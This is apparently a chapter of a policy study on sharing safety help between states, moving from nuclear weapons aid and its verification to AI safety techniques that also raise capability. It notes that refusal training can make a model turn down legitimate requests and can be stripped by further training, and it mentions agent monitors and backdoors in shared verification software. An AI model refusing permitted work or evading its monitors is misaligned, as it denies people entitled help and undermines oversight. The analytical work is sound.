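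The last factor is how far the programme has advanced. Feaver and Niou distinguish four phases: before the state has a weapon, after it has one but before deployment, during deployment, and after full deployment. Early safety help may reward a state that could still be persuaded to stop. Once the state has deployed its weapons, persuasion has probably failed and attacking it could provoke nuclear retaliation, so the case for helping is stronger.

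Relations with a small enemy, such as North Korea, can be modelled as a signalling game, in which each side acts partly to influence what the other believes about it. North Korea wants any American government, however aggressive, to decide against attacking. The United States wants any North Korean government to decide against deploying nuclear weapons. An early offer of safety help could therefore be a mistake even if the device were harmless, because North Korea might take it as a sign that the United States had ruled out an attack.

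By 2001 Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons and the United States needed its cooperation in Afghanistan, so a pragmatist would have favoured helping. But the United States still had to choose between providing guards and training or a lock for the weapons, and law and mistrust restricted that choice.

### Reviews that need no transfer

A state can also encourage others to check their own weapons without giving them any device. In October 2024 the European Leadership Network (2024) met French officials and experts in Paris to discuss "fail-safe" reviews, in which a state examines its own protections against accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. As with the 1962 speeches, the idea can spread without anyone revealing how a weapon works.

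Participants said French procedures, though largely classified, had helped inspire an American review in 1991. They thought France's system could serve as a model for other nuclear states, particularly because the people responsible for security are separate from those who would carry out a launch order. But some worried that openness about safeguards could weaken deterrence.

A self-review also depends on the state's willingness to look for faults. The French officials were confident in their existing checks and saw no immediate need for an independent review. That confidence may be justified, but an outsider can't tell from a classified review whether a state has found its weak points.

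## How donors try to enforce the limit

A donor that has set a limit needs a way to check whether its own experts and the recipient are keeping to it. It can approve meetings in advance, put an observer in the room or inspect equipment after delivery. It can also design the help so that the recipient has less to learn from it.

### Agendas and records

In his 1975 order on missile aid to France, Ford required the Pentagon to send his national security adviser the agenda of every meeting for approval and a written record afterwards. The Pentagon seems to have treated the approval as a formality. When it submitted an agenda for the first missile meeting under the order, planned for October, it implied that the meeting would go ahead unless the White House objected.

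Lodal and Sonnenfeldt wanted to establish that silence didn't count as consent. They drafted a formal approval, but on their advice Kissinger agreed to withhold it until the Pentagon delivered three papers they had requested more than a month earlier. These were a fuller plan for carrying out Ford's order, an analysis of possible help with protecting submarines, and a legal analysis of testing French materials in Nevada.

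By approving agendas, the White House gained some leverage over the Pentagon but learned little about what the engineers would say. The French planned to spend most of the October meeting describing their M-4 missile and the results of recent tests, which left the Americans little to do but listen. But an engineer who hears about a failed test will probably ask about it, and nobody can put that question on an agenda beforehand.

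A written record covers the conversation itself, but only the parts the note-taker noticed and chose to include. An official who has said too much may not realise it and is unlikely to write it down. Both tools require little more than staff time and some delay.

The reviewers could also widen the limit themselves. Because Ford had authorised help with hardening, Lodal and Sonnenfeldt concluded in the same memorandum that France could buy or use American plasma generators to test its re-entry vehicles, and Kissinger approved that too.

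### Monitors at foreign launches

Monitors at technical meetings can hear questions that are not on the agenda. When the United States let its companies launch satellites on Chinese, Russian and Ukrainian rockets, it negotiated the right to send Defense Department monitors to technical meetings and launches. Most exporters also had to write a technology control plan explaining how they would keep foreign staff away from restricted equipment and data.

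The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Export Controls* (1999) examined 43 launch campaigns that the government had licensed since 1989. For eight, the Commerce Department had required neither monitors nor a control plan, partly because of a dispute about who should pay. Commerce thought charging exporters for monitors amounted to an export fee, which the law prohibited. The Pentagon had no staff or money set aside for monitoring, so it usually sent nobody unless the exporter paid.

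State and Pentagon officials reviewed the eight licences and didn't object. They assumed the companies would also need a State Department licence that included the missing conditions, but none of the companies obtained one.

GAO found possible violations or monitoring problems in 14 of the 43 campaigns, and transfers of sensitive technology in at least three. The true number could be higher. Pentagon officials told GAO they didn't know whether anyone had passed on restricted technology at the unmonitored meetings. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Impacts to U.S. National Security of Advanced Satellite Technology Exports* (1999), the Pentagon's records were too incomplete to show which meetings monitors had attended.

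Two of the three transfers took place during the unmonitored reviews of the Apstar 2 and Intelsat 708 failures, but monitors approved at least part of the third. In 1994 a Chinese company was having trouble with a kick motor, a small solid-fuel rocket that pushes a satellite into a higher orbit. The motor had failed in two of five tests. Engineers from the American company Martin Marietta offered to help, with the monitors' approval. They found inconsistencies in the Chinese data, recommended better test procedures and insulation, and pointed out that the Chinese engineers didn't appreciate the importance of predicting a motor's performance before testing it.

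That last point describes a method that applies equally well to a missile's motor. The monitors may have told Martin Marietta that the rules permitted some of this work, although only the State and Commerce departments could decide that. The company also sent its Chinese customer ten copies of its unedited analysis before the Pentagon had reviewed it. State Department officials thought the transfer did no significant harm to national security. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence considered it unacceptable to transfer anything that made Chinese launches more reliable, even with a licence and a monitor.

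Monitors can catch an exporter who ignores the rules, but they are less useful when they themselves misunderstand the rules or want to be helpful.

Monitors who know the technology well enough to recognise a valuable remark are also expensive and hard to keep. After Congress tightened the rules in 1998, the Pentagon created a monitoring division with 42 staff, and exporters had to cover its full cost. Officials worried that constant travel and long stays at remote launch sites would drive qualified monitors away, and companies feared a shortage. Licensing could also slow down. In a sample of earlier applications, GAO found an average wait of 144 days at Commerce and 244 at State, though the State figure came from only three licences.

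### End-use checks

After delivery, a donor can send someone to check where its equipment went. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal year 2025 recorded 1,840 such checks on dual-use goods in 73 countries. Only 54 took place before the government issued a licence, and the rest took place after shipment. The bureau processed about 30,500 licence applications in calendar year 2025, so it probably visited only a small share of the recipients.

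The State Department runs a similar programme, Blue Lantern, for arms that companies sell abroad. In fiscal year 2025 it began checks on more than 390 licences or applications and closed more than 350 cases, 27% of them with an unfavourable result, according to *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements*, the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary of the official report. Officials use a watch list to help choose whom to check, so the 27% isn't an estimate of how many buyers cheat. The most common problem, found in 55 cases, was that the foreign party refused to cooperate, which is suspicious but leaves the donor without knowing what happened to the goods.

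The Pentagon checks weapons that the US government itself transfers. For the most sensitive ones, officials visit once a year to assess security and compare serial numbers with a list. One official told GAO that he always checked the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, examined the missile for tampering. GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) noted that these checks were not designed to detect whether a recipient was using a weapon for a forbidden purpose. News reports or social media revealed at least 12 of the 158 possible violations on the Pentagon's list.

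End-use checks work best for objects that stay in one place. Suppose a donor supplies 30 fire-resistant warhead containers and teaches the recipient's welders to repair them. An inspector can count the containers every year, but he can't tell whether the welders also use the technique on casings for a new missile. To find out, he would need access to the missile factory, which few recipients would allow.

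### Sealed units

A donor can try to limit what the recipient learns, rather than monitor how it uses that knowledge. Suppose a recipient wants to find cracks in the solid fuel of its missiles. The donor could teach the recipient's engineers to interpret ultrasound echoes, or lend them a sealed scanner that shows only "pass" or "fail". Either kind of help makes the missiles more reliable, but the recipient learns much less about inspecting fuel from the sealed scanner.

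The donor could also set the scanner to work only on motors of one diameter, which would make it useless for a wider next-generation missile. This enforces an object limit more reliably than a promise does, at least until the recipient bypasses the setting.

The recipient's engineers can still learn how large a crack the donor considers dangerous by cutting cracks of known depth into blocks of fuel and scanning each block. They could also open the scanner and copy its contents before the donor's next visit, when a good seal would show that it had been opened.

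Sealing also makes the recipient more dependent and more suspicious. When the scanner breaks, only the donor can repair it. The scanner might also record the condition of every missile it examines, and the seal that protects the donor's method prevents the recipient from checking. The donor could avoid this problem by sending its own technician to do the scanning, but the technician would then see the missiles.

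### The UK–Norway trials

Designers of equipment for nuclear warhead inspections have worked on this problem of mutual suspicion. Inspectors need to confirm that a closed container holds a warhead or part of one without learning its design. A device called an information barrier measures the object, compares the measurement with an agreed standard and displays only whether the object passed.

Norway and the United Kingdom (2010) described a barrier they had designed together, and each country built a prototype. A germanium detector picks up gamma rays from the container. Each radioactive material emits gamma rays at its own set of energies, so the readings identify what is inside. An electronic unit checks the readings against the declared material. It shows a green light if there is enough of that material and a red light if there isn't, then deletes the data.

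The warhead's owner has to trust that the device won't leak secrets, and the inspectors have to trust that the owner hasn't rigged it to give a false pass. The designers therefore used ordinary commercial parts in separate modules. Before a measurement, inspectors can ask the owner to replace any module and take the original away to examine. Afterwards, they can examine every module except the data processor, which handled the secret readings.

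The two countries tried the barrier in June 2009 at a mock dismantlement facility in Norway. They swapped roles to avoid teaching the Norwegians anything about weapons. Norway played Torland, a nuclear-armed state scrapping its last ten bombs. Britain played Luvania, a state without nuclear weapons that had come to verify the dismantlement of one of those bombs. Radioactive cobalt-60 stood in for the bomb's plutonium core.

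Torland took away the inspectors' phones and watches and supplied all the equipment they used inside. The inspectors first swept the rooms for radiation to check that nobody had hidden material there. They then had seals placed inside the facility to show whether anyone removed material during the work. Each seal had glitter scattered at random in glue, so the inspectors could compare photographs to see whether Torland had replaced it.

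Next, Torland presented a container that supposedly held the bomb, and the barrier showed green. Torland's staff took the bomb apart over several days and called the inspectors in at agreed points. Each time, the inspectors used the barrier on the container that supposedly held the core and ordinary radiation detectors on all the others. Containers with no radioactivity could leave the building. The core's container got new seals and finally went to a monitored store.

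The barrier showed green all four times. The inspectors were highly confident that they had followed the same object throughout, and Torland was satisfied that it had revealed no secrets. But the inspectors couldn't be sure that the object had ever been a bomb, because a green light showed only that the right material was present, and a dishonest owner could have put that material in an empty casing. Norway and Britain called this the "initialisation problem" and had no solution to it.

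The exercise also had practical failures. Some seals peeled off the painted walls, and the inspectors found it almost impossible to seal vehicles properly. At times the inspectors outnumbered Torland's staff, so they could have taken measurements unsupervised. Sweeping and sealing took a long time. The teams only pretended to check the equipment for tampering, so the exercise didn't test whether the barrier could resist a determined cheat.

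Norway and the United Kingdom report in *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* that by 2015 they had developed the barrier to check whether the ratio of plutonium-239 to plutonium-240 was above an agreed threshold. Weapon designers prefer plutonium with little plutonium-240. The threshold has to stay fixed because repeated measurements at different thresholds could reveal the exact ratio.

An information barrier protects a warhead's owner because it gives an inspector only a yes or no, which isn't enough to build anything. It does less to protect a donor of technical help, because a yes or no may be all the recipient needs, as it was for the French re-entry materials in Nevada. It could be more useful for end-use checks. For example, a donor that had supplied a coded lock might use a barrier to confirm that the recipient had installed it, without seeing inside the warhead.

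During the trials, the Torland team also realised that several harmless answers could become sensitive in combination. Norway and the United Kingdom suggested that a host could agree to requests "in principle" but answer none until it had seen them all. American officials could have used this rule with the French, whose open-ended series of questions had worried Foster.

### Why a breach is hard to prove

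Even a donor that knew everything about the recipient's new weapon would not know what the recipient could have built alone. Suppose a donor helps repair an existing missile in 2030 but forbids any help with its successor. The successor enters service in 2037, earlier than the donor expected. The table compares what the donor sees with two possible timelines in which it gave no help.

| Event | What the donor sees | No help, strong engineers | No help, weak engineers |
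|---|---|---|---|
| Existing missile repaired | 2030 | 2031 | 2034 |
| Successor first flies | 2034 | 2034 | 2039 |
| Successor enters service | 2037 | 2037 | 2042 |

The donor can't tell from the dates whether its help sped up the successor missile. The dates would be the same whether the recipient's engineers were strong and the help saved them only a year on the repair, or they were weak and it brought the successor forward by five years. Even if the donor knew the help had sped up the successor, it couldn't tell whether one of its engineers broke the rules or the recipient applied permitted lessons to the new missile.

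An early success is still some evidence of a breach. Suppose the donor thinks there is a 20% chance that someone gave forbidden help, and that the successor had a 90% chance of being ready by 2037 with that help and a 40% chance without it. If the successor is ready by then, the probability of a breach rises to 0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4), or 36%. That would justify asking questions, but few governments would accuse an ally on that basis.

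The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence found no evidence that American technology had gone into China's deployed long-range missiles, most of which China had developed before the first satellite exports. It warned that any effect on newer missiles might not be apparent for several years, if ever. Even then, China's own improvements and help from other countries would make the American contribution hard to measure. The committee thought the other countries' help had probably been more important than American help.

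The committee knew of no kick motor failures after Martin Marietta gave its advice. The advice may have worked, or the Chinese engineers may have fixed the motor themselves.

Donors can also struggle to establish what their own side revealed. When the State and Defense departments assessed the Apstar 2 review in 1998, they had only some of the documents Hughes had given China, and the Pentagon could only infer how much know-how Hughes had shared along with them.

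Copied details can provide better proof. If the new missile has the same unusual valve or design mistake as the donor's, the recipient probably got it from the donor. Mapmakers have added fictional streets to catch anyone who copies their maps. A donor of safety assistance can hardly plant mistakes in its advice, though, and a copied valve wouldn't show how much time the recipient had saved.

### Who wants to find a breach

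The engineers doing the work are usually best placed to notice a breach, but they tend to want the work to continue. They enjoy solving the problem and get to know their counterparts, and reporting a breach could end the project. In the UK–Norway exercise, inspectors and hosts became friendlier over the week. The two countries thought this could help build trust, but warned that both sides needed to keep some professional distance.

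The officials who run end-use checks can have similar conflicts. A Defense Department official told GAO that American staff abroad might not report poorly secured night vision devices because they feared harming relations with the host country. In a separate review of firearms exports, GAO found that trade officials might help a foreign distributor find business and later have to check it.

The legal penalty can make officials even more reluctant to report violations. Under American law, a recipient that has substantially violated its agreement can't receive more weapons until the president determines that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't recur. An official who investigates a broken seal might therefore jeopardize a large arms sale. A smaller penalty, such as suspending one type of help for six months, might lead to more honest reports.

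The State Department has investigated slowly and kept poor records. Of the 158 incidents on the Pentagon's list in February 2025, 53 were still open, and 23 of those were more than three years old. The department had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. GAO examined 12 incidents and found that officials had approved at least $46 billion in new arms sales to the countries involved while the investigations were open. Some of the incidents may have been trivial, but the department could document its findings or actions for only two of them. It blamed competing duties and ad hoc procedures, so overwork may explain these problems as much as reluctance does. The department did suspend security assistance to the country responsible in at least one confirmed case.

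A donor that gives help to gain influence has a further reason not to look for breaches, because proof of one would force it to choose between ignoring the proof and losing the influence. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt came close to this attitude in 1975, when they worried more about embarrassment than about what France would gain. They warned Kissinger that the Nevada test results might reach the French, but they considered the risk very small because the public was unlikely to find out.

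Donors can reduce these conflicts by having people with no stake in the cooperation do the checking. Norway and Britain had an independent organisation, the Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC), observe their work. This is much harder when the cooperation is secret, as it was with France, because every outside observer is another person who might reveal it.

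## AI safety techniques that also improve the model

A PAL is a distinct part of a weapon, so a donor can at least identify what it is sharing. Language models, the AI systems that answer questions and write code, have few such parts. Developers can put filters around a model, but much of what makes it safe comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers called parameters. The same parameters hold the model's knowledge, skills and tendency to refuse dangerous requests, so training that changes one of these often changes the others.

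A capability externality is a gain in general performance that comes as a side effect of safety work. A donor that shares a technique with a large capability externality provides capability uplift, even when both sides want only safety.

### Training on human feedback

Training on human feedback is the best-known safety technique that also improves the model. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text, so at this stage it continues text and doesn't reliably answer questions. If a user asks how to reset a router, it may produce more questions about routers, because lists of questions are common online.

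Developers then train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Next, the model produces several answers to the same request, and people rank them. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to score answers so that the scores predict these rankings. In the usual formula, the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are their scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Finally, developers train the language model on new requests to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from where it started.

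People who rank a model's answers for training look for helpfulness, truth and harmlessness together, and often can't separate them. An answer that gets a medicine dose wrong is both useless and dangerous, so training the model to avoid such answers makes it safer and more useful.

In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained this way, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The trained models also made up facts less often, but they scored lower on some standard tests, a loss researchers called an "alignment tax". Anthropic found in the same year that small models became much worse after this training, while its larger ones did as well as before or better. These models are long obsolete, but they showed that a safety technique could improve a model for users as much as making it far larger.

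Human feedback probably added few new facts to the models. It mostly made their existing knowledge easier to access. That still counts as uplift for a recipient, because a model that has the relevant knowledge but answers a question with more questions is of little use.

### Small errors over long tasks

Safety work that prevents mistakes has an even larger effect on agents, which are models that carry out a task through many actions. If each step succeeds independently with probability p, and one error ruins the task, the chance of finishing t steps is p^t. Setting this to one half and taking logarithms gives the task length that the agent completes half the time:

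t = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

If a model completes each step of a task correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the other steps, it has a 50% chance of completing about 69 steps without an error. Raising that probability to 0.999 increases the number to about 693 steps, but it would raise the score on a one-step test by less than one percentage point.

Suppose a donor gives a partner a checking program to prevent accidents. The partner's agent gets 1% of its steps wrong. The program catches nine in ten of these errors, and the agent then redoes those steps correctly. If the partner keeps giving the agent 69-step tasks, it will now finish about 93% of them instead of half. If the partner moves on to 693-step tasks, half will still fail, but each success will be worth much more. The gain in task length has no ceiling in this formula, unlike the gain from making missiles more reliable.

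*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derived this formula and tested whether real models behave that way. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model needed no outside knowledge and no plan of its own, so any error was a failure to carry out simple instructions.

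Nearly all the models got the first step right. But even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point.

The errors weren't independent. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues altered the record of earlier turns in the model's context. When they inserted more wrong answers, accuracy at turn 100 fell further. A model trained to continue text apparently continues its own pattern of mistakes. Very large models performed well with a long record if it was correct, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. For models like these, catching an early mistake helps more than the formula implies, because it also prevents later ones.

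Models trained to reason at length before answering didn't have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could also complete far more steps in one turn while staying at least 80% accurate, with GPT-5 reaching 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If the steps were independent, that would mean about one error in 10,000 steps for GPT-5 and one in 2,000 for Claude. At those rates, both models would get full marks on almost any short test.

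Adding numbers is a narrow test, and the scoring gave models no credit for noticing and fixing their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues accept that doing well on this test is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks.

### How long a task models can finish

METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI systems, uses a measure closer to real work. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to each model's results to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 50% or 80% of the time. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

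| Model | Released | 50% success | 80% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 32 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 1 h 10 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 h | 3 h 6 min |

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in June 2026, had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours 18 minutes. METR warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

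The gap between the two columns roughly indicates how much a partner could gain from help with reliability. A partner that requires 80% success can give Mythos Preview tasks of about three hours. If a donor's fix let the model complete 16-hour tasks at the same rate, the partner could give it tasks about five times as long.

But ordinary slips can't explain the whole gap. If every minute of work carried the same independent risk of failure, the 50% figure would be ln(0.5)/ln(0.8), or 3.1 times the 80% figure. It is at least 5.2 times for Mythos Preview and about 10 times for Opus 4.6. METR's results for GPT-5 suggest that this is because failures are concentrated in particular tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times,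 so a model with a 50% chance of success on every run would pass all six on only one task in 64.

A checking program would help most with tasks the model sometimes completes and sometimes fails. It may not help with tasks the model always fails, if the model lacks the skill they require. Helping to make a model more reliable therefore provides less uplift than the simple formula implies, though still a lot.

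The estimates are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler found that a plausible systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, although the rate of growth barely changed. The choice of statistical model matters more as AI models run out of hard tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a correction that cut recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A donor therefore couldn't expect a limit such as "no more than double the task length" to restrict every recipient equally.

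Agents perform worse at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that its agents' success rate on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* calculated from company data that agents reached 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The 16-minute figure includes Naam's upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools.

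Critics of AI use this gap to argue that progress is less impressive than it looks. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus objects that a graph of 50% success doesn't measure reliability, which he considers the main problem with these systems. If he is right, a donor should worry more about helping a recipient make its models reliable, because that would supply what those models most lack.

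### Whether safety scores measure capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to measure how far safety and capability overlap. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics, medical knowledge and common sense. They combined each model's scores into the single number that best captured how the models differed, which accounted for about 71% of the variation. For each safety benchmark, they then ranked the models by this number and by their safety score, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed.

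Ren and colleagues treated a correlation with general capabilities below 40% as low. MT-Bench, which tests whether a model gives the kind of answers people prefer, had a correlation of 78.7%. Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models, had one of 62.1%. The average correlation between two capability benchmarks was 67.5%. A company that trained a larger model would therefore tend to improve on these "alignment" tests without doing any safety research, and it could advertise the gain as safety progress, which they call safetywashing.

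Ren and colleagues also found it hard to predict which safety benchmarks would correlate with capability. One argument is that alignment concerns how easily people can direct a model, which has nothing to do with what the model can do. Another is that people prefer clever assistants, so training a model to please them makes it cleverer. Both arguments sound reasonable, so the researchers wanted anyone introducing a safety benchmark to report its correlation with capability.

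All 26 models are now obsolete, and later work has moved from chat to agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) proposes twelve measures of reliability that don't depend on average accuracy. They cover consistency, robustness to small changes in the task, the ability to predict failure, and the severity of failures. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy improved much more than reliability. By these measures, reliability is at least partly separate from capability.

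A donor that helps make an agent more consistent can make it more useful even if its accuracy doesn't change. Suppose one agent passes the same 80 out of 100 tasks every time, while another has an 80% chance of passing each task. Both are 80% accurate, but the owner of the consistent agent can learn which 80 tasks it handles reliably and stop checking its work on them. Help that made the second agent as consistent as the first would therefore free many hours of staff time without raising its accuracy. The reliability measures are good evidence that researchers can measure consistency and accuracy separately, but much weaker evidence that a donor can share only one of them.

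### What a correlation can't show

A correlation across models doesn't show that any particular technique transfers capability. Suppose three models score 1, 2 and 3 on both capability and safety. A new technique adds five points to each model's safety score and nothing to its capability score. The technique is pure safety assistance, but the correlation is still perfect because the order of the models hasn't changed.

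Safety and capability scores can also rise together because a third factor raises both. Richer countries tend to have both faster cars and more people wearing seat belts, but a seat belt doesn't make a car faster. For AI models, that factor may be computing power. Ren and colleagues found a 79.8% correlation between MT-Bench scores and the computing power used in training, almost exactly as strong as the correlation between MT-Bench scores and capability.

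This objection is right, and it limits what a donor can learn from *Safetywashing*. The study is good evidence about benchmarks. A donor that promised to raise a partner's MT-Bench score would in effect be promising a more capable model. To learn what a technique does, researchers have to train the same model with and without it. The early experiments on human feedback did this and found that the effect depended on the model's size. A donor that tested a technique only on its own models could therefore misjudge its effect on a recipient's models.

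A low correlation shows that a benchmark measures something other than general skill, but a technique that improves the score might still raise capability. However, Ren and colleagues point to earlier methods that made models much more robust without necessarily making them more capable, so safety gains can sometimes be separated from capability gains.

### Which techniques carry the most performance

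The table sorts six kinds of safety work by how much performance a recipient would probably gain. The order is a judgement based on how each technique works, since the studies above measured only some of them.

| Technique | Performance it carries | How it can reduce usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction and robustness | High | Checking takes time and computing power |
| Instruction following | High | Training can weaken some other skills |
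| Interpretability | Modest, but could grow | Little direct effect |
| Monitoring | Low, unless it also catches ordinary mistakes | False alarms interrupt work |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Low for scores, higher for the tests themselves | Results may delay a release |
| Refusal training | Very low | The model turns down some harmless requests |

Among safety techniques, error correction improves the model most, because lowering the error rate at each step lets the model complete longer tasks. Instruction following ranks close behind, since armies and companies want a model that does what it is told for much the same reasons as safety researchers.

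Interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model, such as which internal signals represent deception. If researchers can find the signals that lead to a lie, they may also be able to find those that lead to a wrong answer in mathematics, and correct them. Interpretability is a method, like the fault diagnosis that Hughes taught Chinese engineers, so the recipient can keep using it on later models.

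Monitoring usually means that a second program watches an agent and stops it if it does something dangerous. This doesn't change the agent, but it can make the agent less useful. If the monitor wrongly stops one harmless action in 100, it will interrupt about half of all 69-step tasks. But a monitor that also spots ordinary mistakes is an error corrector. An owner with a good monitor may also give the agent access to systems that would otherwise be off limits.

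Dangerous-capability tests measure whether a model could, for example, help someone break into a computer network. A recipient who sees only the score learns little about how to improve the model, but access to the tasks behind it is more useful because developers can train on them. METR requires companies that run models for its tests not to retain data from its private tasks, which helps keep those tasks out of later training.

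Refusal training teaches a model to turn down harmful requests. It comes closest to pure safety assistance because its purpose is to make the model do less. The model may also refuse legitimate requests, such as when a nurse asks what dose is fatal in order to avoid giving it. A state that wants the model for military work has little reason to accept refusal training, and may be able to remove the refusals with further training.

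### A target-recognition model in fog

The same problem arises with military models that process images. Suppose a partner's drones use a model to detect mobile missile launchers in camera images. The model finds 90% of launchers on clear days but only 40% in fog, when it also mistakes far more buses for launchers. A donor offers to make the model robust to fog so that the partner won't fire on a bus.

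The donor's engineers take clear photographs that people have already labelled, add artificial fog and train the model to give the same answers for the foggy versions. The model now finds 85% of launchers in fog and rarely mistakes a bus for one. It might score no better than before on a standard test of clear photographs. A study that used such a test to measure capability would count the fix as a safety improvement with no capability gain.

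The partner's gain depends on how careful it was before. The next table shows how many launchers the model would find in a year if there were fog on 120 days and one launcher passed the drones each day.

| Partner's habit before the fix | Found before | Found after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flew in fog anyway | 268.5 | 322.5 | 20% |
| Grounded the drones in fog | 220.5 | 322.5 | 46% |

The careful partner gains more than twice as much capability but almost no safety, because it wasn't endangering buses before. A donor that prefers to help responsible partners would see the largest capability uplift in those partners.

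The partner can also give up some of the added safety to find still more launchers. The model reports a launcher when its confidence passes a set level, and the partner could lower that level until buses are in as much danger as before. If the donor shares the training method as well as the finished model, the partner can use that method to train models to find launchers that an enemy has hidden with smoke.

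A smaller fix would teach the model to recognise fog and report that it can't identify objects in it. This would protect the buses and find no launchers in fog. The partner that used to fly in fog anyway would find 220.5 launchers instead of 268.5, so it might well turn the feature off. The careful partner would find the same number as before if it kept grounding its drones, but it could now fly them on days when the forecast was doubtful, since the model would warn it if fog came in.

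## What AI safety help states and firms can share

Most safety training changes the model, as does training a drone's model to see through fog. But some safety work doesn't involve changing a model. For example, two governments can agree how to report an accident, or count the chips in a data centre, without making anyone's AI more capable.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 co-authors, judges four areas of safety research against four risks of joint work between rivals such as the United States and China. Joint work might advance the most capable AI in the world, which would worry a state that wanted the gain for itself or thought nobody should have it. It might help a rival catch up, even if the leader gained nothing. It might expose secrets, including some that aren't about AI. For example, researchers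 have to know where a power grid is weak to estimate how much damage an AI-run cyberattack could do to it. A partner might also sabotage the work by hiding a backdoor in software that both sides use.

Bucknall and colleagues concluded that rivals could share work on verification and protocols more easily than work on infrastructure and evaluations.

### Verification

Verification means confirming a claim that someone has already made. An inspector who asks whether a developer trained a model on a particular dataset is verifying and needs only a yes or no, whereas asking what data the developer used is investigation. Bucknall and colleagues favour verification mainly because nobody learns how to build a better model from confirming a claim.

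Suppose two states agree that neither will train a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations without telling the other. One declares a data centre with 20,000 chips, each doing about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. Together the chips do 8 × 10^18 a second, so they would need 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, to reach the limit. An inspector who confirms the number and type of chips therefore knows that no shorter training run in that building could have broken the agreement, without learning anything about how the owner designs its models.

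Bucknall and colleagues point out, though, that an inspector in a data centre can also see what security systems it has. They compare the problem with the Open Skies Treaty, which let countries fly over one another's territory but only with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. An information barrier like the one Norway and Britain built could similarly limit what the inspector learns.

A state that helps write the checking software could also add a way to fake a pass. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such software in the open and paying people to find its flaws. The history of encryption suggests that this helps but isn't enough. In 2006 the US standards agency published a random number generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, and within about a year outside researchers showed that whoever designed it could have included a backdoor. The agency didn't advise against using it until 2013,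 after leaked documents suggested that the National Security Agency had put one in.

Verification is safe to share partly because much of the research is at an early stage and there is still little to share. Computer scientists can prove that some small programs meet a specification, but they have no comparable method for a large language model.

### Protocols

A protocol is an agreed definition or procedure, such as a definition of an AI incident or steps for protecting a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model). Protocols mostly contain what both sides already know, so Bucknall and colleagues see little risk that these protocols would help a rival catch up. States can also write protocols that specify outcomes without explaining how to achieve them.

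Neither side can learn how to make its AI safer from a protocol that contains only what both already know. Such a protocol can still be useful when the parties know what to do but haven't done it, or when they need to do it in the same way. For example, two countries that count incidents differently can't compare their records, however good those records are.

States can also use standards to favour their own companies, though Bucknall and colleagues consider such cases the exception. They describe how China can impose standards on foreign companies after Chinese firms push them through a UN telecommunications agency, because World Trade Organisation rules require members to use international standards in place of domestic ones.

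### Infrastructure and evaluations

Infrastructure includes computing clusters and the software researchers use to run experiments. It is harder to share safely because it is useful for almost anything. A cluster that can test a monitoring program can also train a model to attack computer networks.

Bucknall and colleagues think shared infrastructure is unlikely to give a rival an undetected advantage, since every partner has access to it and can see what the others are doing. But even with equal access, the partner with less computing power gains proportionally more. If one state has 100,000 chips and the other has 10,000, a shared cluster that gives each the use of 5,000 more adds 5% to the leader's computing power and 50% to the follower's.

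Evaluations measure what a model can do or how it behaves. They don't improve the model directly, but evaluators often have to find techniques that bring out its best performance, and others can use those techniques too. Telling early language models to "think step by step" raised their scores on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A developer who wants a model to have a dangerous skill can also use a good test of that skill to check whether training is working.

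Some evaluations avoid these problems. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could work together on tests for false or biased answers, or on how to make test results reliable in general. They also think that tests of monitoring systems carry less risk than tests of the models themselves.

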